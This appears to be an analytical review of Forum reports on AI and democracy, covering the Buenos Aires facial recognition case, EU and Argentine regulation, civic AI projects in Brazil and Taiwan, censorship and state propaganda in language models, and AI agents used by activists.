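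The suspension has ended on condition that someone can audit the system, according to Abel's October article *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (2026), which relies heavily on ODIA's president. The type of audit is still undecided. The simplest kind compares the system's inputs with its outputs. It could reveal bias, but it would not necessarily have identified the 15,459 people who should never have been in the search engine. For that, an auditor needs the records of who loaded each name and why.

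The city now plans to have judges request each upload, and its vendor may not train AI on the city's camera footage. Both would be improvements, but the new vendor is reportedly Clearview AI, an American company that Amnesty accuses of exploiting people's biometric data on a mass scale without sufficient legal grounds.

The lawsuit exposed the facts and kept the cameras from searching for faces for more than four years. It had less effect on how governments buy such systems. Costa's *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* identifies the procurement process and commercial secrecy as blind spots in the 2023 appeals ruling. The city also kept adding cameras during the suspension, and similar systems advanced in several Argentine provinces, according to Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025).

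### What lawmakers have done since

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the binding law that participants wanted. Since February 2025 it has generally banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include searching for suspects in serious crimes. Even then, the police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The original Buenos Aires system would probably have broken these rules, since CELS complained that its wanted list included people sought for minor offenses, but a narrower version might be allowed.

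The Act also addresses one of the loopholes by covering AI that companies supply free of charge, including in free trials, although a city's own procurement rules may still not apply. The other loophole remains, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. Public bodies will have to assess how many high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, but the public will not be able to see police entries in the EU's register of such systems.

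Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Europe has therefore adopted much of what the workshop asked for, but developers and public bodies don't yet have to do most of it. Binding law may still be the right remedy, but the delay shows that companies and governments can gain more than a year to comply even after a law has passed.

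In Argentina, a bill in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2025), the lower house of Congress, would regulate police use of facial recognition. It defines an algorithmic audit as an independent technical evaluation of a system's accuracy, biases and compliance with the rules, which is close to what the parties in Buenos Aires couldn't agree on. But the bill would cover the provinces and the city of Buenos Aires only if they opted in, so it might not have changed the Buenos Aires case, which best illustrates the need for it.

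### Two objections

A small CSO can't pursue all these remedies, and the report doesn't rank them. That is understandable, since the participants didn't agree on an order and the right one depends on the country. Suing, for example, makes much more sense where judges are independent. Participants advised concentrating on whatever part of the problem is open to change at a given moment.

That is a fair answer for a workshop summary, but some remedies depend on others, and the report could have emphasized this more. In Buenos Aires, the court ordered tests of software that neither the city nor its contractor could open. A clause giving auditors access would have been easy to add before the city signed the contract and was very hard to obtain afterward. This suggests that CSOs should usually try to influence the terms of purchase first and litigate only if that fails.

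The other objection is that a focus on human choices and present harms gives too little weight to autonomous systems and longer-term risks. Kerley mentions long-term risks, and the participants' complaint was that talk of imminent doom drew attention away from harms already under way. That complaint was reasonable in 2023, because the police had already detained innocent people because of a faulty database. Human responsibility also matters when a system acts largely on its own, since a company built it and somebody decided to switch it on. Audits and binding law could apply to such systems too.

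But this reply deals better with who should answer for the damage than with how to prevent it. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision and can do things nobody chose or foresaw. The report concedes that even developers struggle to explain why their models reach particular conclusions, and that responsibility is harder to assign when one organization builds its system on top of another's. It offers no remedy for a system that its developers can't reliably control. "Not implementing the system at all" comes closest, but Kerley records it as advice to public agencies and CSOs considering a project, not to the companies building the most powerful models.

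## Civic groups, generative AI and the alternative to digital control

The Buenos Aires workshop was mostly about restraining the AI that governments and companies use. In December 2023 the Forum held another workshop, on how civic groups could use AI themselves. Kerley's essay "AI for Civil Society", the lead piece in Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci's *Leveraging AI for Democracy*, draws on the second workshop.

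The essay opens with activists in Belarus and Kenya who used chatbots. The Belarusian regime had driven most of the opposition underground or abroad before the February 2024 parliamentary elections, so the opposition put up a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar as its candidate. Opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya pointed out that the regime couldn't arrest the chatbot. That summer, Kenyan protesters built one chatbot to share information about an unpopular bill to raise taxes and another, Corrupt Politicians GPT, to share information about wrongdoing by politicians.

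A tool that explains a tax bill has to be accurate, unlike a joke candidate, which only needs to attract attention. Kerley doesn't report how many people used these chatbots or how accurate they were, so they show little beyond what activists can build.

### What a group should ask first

Kerley is concerned about a gap in power. A few rich companies, mostly in Silicon Valley or China, train the largest models, and governments and corporations with large datasets are in the best position to build on them. Civic groups can buy the finished product, but companies don't design it for civic work, and it often fits poorly outside rich countries. For example, if the training data contain few women in politics, an image generator may draw only male candidates. Errors also do more harm in civic work. A detail invented by a chatbot embarrasses a company if it appears in an advertisement, but could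 ruin an innocent official if it appears in a corruption report.

She suggests that a group consider four questions before it adopts AI:

- Where does AI make sense? Chasing a trend can cost a group its privacy or security, and building a custom tool for a one-off project may take longer than doing the work by hand.
- Which tool fits? Older and simpler software is often enough. One participant's organization found corruption in public procurement with graph algorithms, which trace links between people and companies.
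- Where will the skills come from? Existing staff know the group's needs best. Universities may work to a different timetable, and companies may want rights to the data.
- What part can the group play in building AI? Few can afford to train a large language model, but some can fine-tune a public one, which means training it further on their own material, or collect data for others to use.

Kerley mentions donors only in passing, though paying for upkeep may be the hardest part.

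### Reading Brazil's public records

Fernanda Campagnucci's essay in the same collection describes two projects of Open Knowledge Brasil, a group that campaigns for open government data. Serenata de Amor ("Love Serenade"), which civic hackers launched in 2016, checks the expenses of members of Congress. According to Cuducos and Córdova's *Rosie the Robot* (2019), the office that reimburses members receives more than 20,000 claims a month and processes them largely by hand.

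The project's program, Rosie, downloads the claims and combines them with data on the companies that received the money, according to Serenata de Amor's documentation. It then looks for anomalies, for example by comparing the price of a meal with past spending in the same category. If most meals cost between 40 and 80 reais and a member claims 400, Rosie can flag the claim. But it can't determine whether the member cheated, a clerk typed an extra zero or the restaurant was expensive, so a person has to look at the receipt.

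Rosie also tweeted its findings and gained more than 40,000 followers. Its makers wrote in the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot* that success depended heavily on how citizens used the findings. The clearest result in Campagnucci's account is that Congress, under public pressure, began publishing the data in a form software can read directly. She gives no figure for money recovered or members punished.

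People elsewhere in Brazil wanted to copy the project for their city councils but couldn't, because few cities publish expenses in a usable format. So in 2021 Open Knowledge Brasil turned to Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"), which collects the official gazettes where cities announce laws, purchases and staff changes. The gazettes are long PDFs of free text, in which one notice may give a company's full name and another only its tax number. Dozens of volunteers write programs that extract the text and put it in one searchable collection. By 2024 the collection covered more than 410 of Brazil's roughly 5,500 municipalities and 30 percent of its population.

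A language model could then answer questions such as which contractor a city hired to clean a river, and whether the city later extended the contract at great expense. In 2024 Campagnucci described this mostly as a potential use. General chatbots often invent results, and older language software struggles with Portuguese. Lawyers and other specialists have to check the labels used to train a model and the answers it gives, and their time can cost more than the technology. Donors are often reluctant to pay for this work.

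The project's measurable achievement so far is therefore the collection itself. Brazil's Ministry of Finance uses it to monitor municipal notices, according to information that Open Knowledge Brasil supplied for *Querido Diário*, an entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry of open-source projects. A reviewer for the registry failed the project on privacy in August 2023, then passed it in October after the group clarified its application. The group says it only republishes what cities have already made public. That may satisfy the law, but a civil servant's sick leave is much easier to find in one searchable collection than in hundreds of PDFs. By combining records this way, civic groups can create the same risk that Kerley sees in government data fusion.

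They may also pay too little attention to errors in their software. Fernanda Odilla of the BIT-ACT research project studied 31 official and civic anticorruption AI projects in Brazil and found little concern about biased code (BIT-ACT, 2023).

### Helping large groups decide

The collection's third essay, by Carl Miller, is about deliberation. Polis, an online platform, groups participants by the opinions they express, then highlights ideas that win support across the groups. Civic hackers in Taiwan used it after the 2014 Sunflower protests to create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws.

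A good Polis consultation costs about $100,000, by its co-founder's estimate, and language models could reduce that by doing much of the summarizing and report writing. They can also translate, so people could deliberate across dozens of languages. But Miller, who has worked on such a project for OpenAI, acknowledges that models may produce biased summaries and that a search for consensus may sideline minorities.

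The harder problem is authority. Karen Yu, a Taiwanese legislator, told Miller that the digital platforms had no authority, and parliament can still ignore what they produce. Making summaries easier to produce won't change that. Miller thinks the most promising uses may be in unions, clubs and parties. This seems right, because a union can promise its members beforehand that it will act on the result.

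### Censorship and propaganda inside the model

Kerley's October 2025 essay considers what governments can do to language models. She argues that as Chinese open models become popular abroad, their built-in censorship will affect more people.

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from outside China, repeating most of the questions in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time and BaiChuan, an older Chinese model, 60 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese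 scientist.

China's censored internet could explain some of this, since models learn from what is online. But if it were the main cause, the Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English. They refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. They also refused far less often when asked 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu therefore think companies are deliberately complying with the government's rules, although their study can't prove it. The tests include only one Chinese model from 2025, so they can't confirm Kerley's claim that censorship tightened during that year.

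Because the models are open, users can alter them. One of the American models in the study was a version of Meta's Llama 2 modified to have fewer restrictions, and programmers can retrain a Chinese model in the same way. Fewer people will think to correct a model that gives a false biography of Liu Xiaobo than one that refuses to answer, because a refusal makes it clear that something is missing.

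Kerley also expects trouble from "sovereign AI", the effort by many governments to have models under national control. A state that controls the main chatbot can shape the answer before anyone sees a link, instead of having to block websites one by one. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer such services to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had done so, according to CEIAS, a think tank on Asia. Kerley gives no example of another government using a national model this way, so this part of her argument is a forecast.

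She also warns that propaganda from censored countries can influence models everywhere, because companies train them on text from across the internet. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in two large collections of training text. They separated outlets under state editorial control, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Among English-language state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

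State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of the total. Much of the recent jump happened because independent broadcasters began blocking the programs that collect web pages. The "controlled" group also includes Voice of America, which the database behind the study reclassified in 2025.

The danger is much greater in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages, and controlled outlets account for more than half of each share.

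Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles to consult while answering 720 questions about disputed territories. The articles moved answers toward the claims of the country that had published them, especially when written in English. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 tests, rose in 2 and hardly changed in 6. The models were older, and the experiment did not test the effect of training on such articles. Li and colleagues cite a study by Waight and others that did examine training, and found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favorable to China's government.

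Developers can filter such material out. TildeOpen's developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, arguing in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) that Russian law suppresses other views and so distorts what appears online. They mention that Latvia's media regulator restricts access to sites linked to Russian state media. Filtering is reasonable here, but it means someone decides which sources a model may learn from, so developers should publish their criteria.

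American models can also pass on foreign restrictions. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran tests from Australia in which it gave ten models political prompts about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reported that some American models behaved as though authoritarian countries' speech laws applied to users elsewhere. This supports Kerley's view that a technology's country of origin is only part of the problem.

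Beatriz Saab, not Kerley, wrote the Forum's main report on propaganda made with generative AI, and the launch notice by Engelken (2024), in *Manufacturing Deceit*, lists Adam Fivenson as the commentator from the Forum. Saab (2024) argues in her report, *Manufacturing Deceit*, that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, automate and tailor to individuals. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, a network linked to China promoted a book, probably written by AI, that made false sexual allegations against leaders of the ruling party. The network also used the book as a script for AI-made videos. The party kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament.

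Saab acknowledges that it is difficult to link the result to the campaign. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no conclusive evidence that AI content had directly changed any major election in 2024, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. AI also helped Pakistani opposition leader Imran Khan that year, when his party used it to make a video of him giving a speech while he was in prison.

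### Three fronts and no rival monopoly

Kerley thinks civil society can push back in three areas, one of which is censorship. Some groups provide virtual private networks, which carry a user's traffic around a block, and copies of banned sites at new addresses. Others send information into Iran by satellite or challenge laws that punish journalists in Nigeria.

Civic groups also hold governments to account for the technology they use. Kerley gives the example of secret software that assigns judges to cases. A politician could interfere with it and then claim that an objective machine had made the choice. Outside watchdogs can investigate such systems and the contracts behind them, while civic programmers help agencies build better systems.

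Civic groups also design their own tools, because commercial ones may not suit their work well or autocrats may co-opt them. Kerley's examples include anticorruption software, AI that helps investigate war crimes, secure messaging for closed societies and virtual reality that shows how Venezuela treats political prisoners.

None of this should lead to what she calls "an alternative monopoly over the public square". OpenAI's Sam Altman took a different view of how to defend democracy in 2024, when he called for a coalition of like-minded countries to secure the lead in AI. Kerley objects to centralized control on the grounds that no person, institution or machine always knows best, so a free society needs many sources of information and ways to challenge them. There is also a practical reason to agree with her. If democracies built one trusted platform, whoever won the next election might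 control it, whereas a government would have to find and shut down a hundred small projects one by one.

The drawbacks are duplication and weak coordination. Many small groups may build versions of the same tool and maintain none of them well. The shared clearinghouse for AI projects that Kerley suggested in 2024 would help with this without putting anyone in charge.

### Can small groups keep up?

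Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in the United States and Italy as well as China and Russia. They think AI is a big part of the reason, because it lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than before, and falling prices are making it affordable for poorer states. But the score also covers older tactics such as internet shutdowns, and it can't separate the effect of AI from leaders' growing willingness to repress.

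Feldstein and Joshi cite a handful of successes as evidence on the other side. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters forced leaders from office, and in Hungary the exposure of corruption helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. These are large political changes, but the protesters used smartphones and social media, and Feldstein and Joshi don't show that AI was decisive.

In 2024 Kerley expected AI agents to help activists file requests for public records. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, makes a bolder case in the Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026). He says activists can now use agents to do work in minutes or hours that used to take weeks or months, for $10 or $100 instead of thousands of dollars. He thinks activists may gain more than dictators, who already have investigators and public relations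 firms.

This is plausible for writing reports, designing websites and analyzing documents. But Gladstein's organization, the Human Rights Foundation, runs training camps for these agents, and he gives no figures for groups helped, hours saved or campaigns won. Software also can't give an activist an autocrat's main advantages, such as police and access to phone records. The foundation's newsletter put Russia's spending on AI-powered censorship at $29 million.

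Gladstein warns that AI companies can read activists' prompts or cut off their access. His group offers a model that runs in a sealed part of a cloud computer, where the operator can't see what users write. He also recommends open models that activists can download, which protects their privacy. But many of the popular ones are Chinese, and a group investigating Beijing would have to check those models for the gaps that Pan and Xu found.

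He then proposes an "organizational brain", an AI that draws on staff meetings, weekly updates and internal chats to answer the leadership's questions. His example is a prodemocracy group in Turkey with twenty employees. The AI could save them days of paperwork, but it would also put the group's plans and contacts in one place, where police who got hold of an unlocked phone could retrieve them by asking the AI.

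None of these authors measures how much AI helps both autocrats and civic groups, so it is still unknown which benefit more overall. The answer probably depends on the task. A watchdog can expose a corrupt contract without matching a ministry's budget, and AI can lower the cost of finding one. Keeping millions of people connected during a shutdown takes equipment and staff every day, so a state's money matters much more there.

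The 2025 funding cuts, which also reached NED's partners, hurt even groups that use AI well. Agents can take over some of the paperwork, but the lawyers who check Querido Diário's results still need to be paid. Civic projects can also disappear after years of useful work. Achados e Pedidos, the largest collection of requests and replies under Brazil's access to information law, closed on January 31, 2026, after nine years (Mendes, 2026, *TB and Abraji close the largest data repository*).
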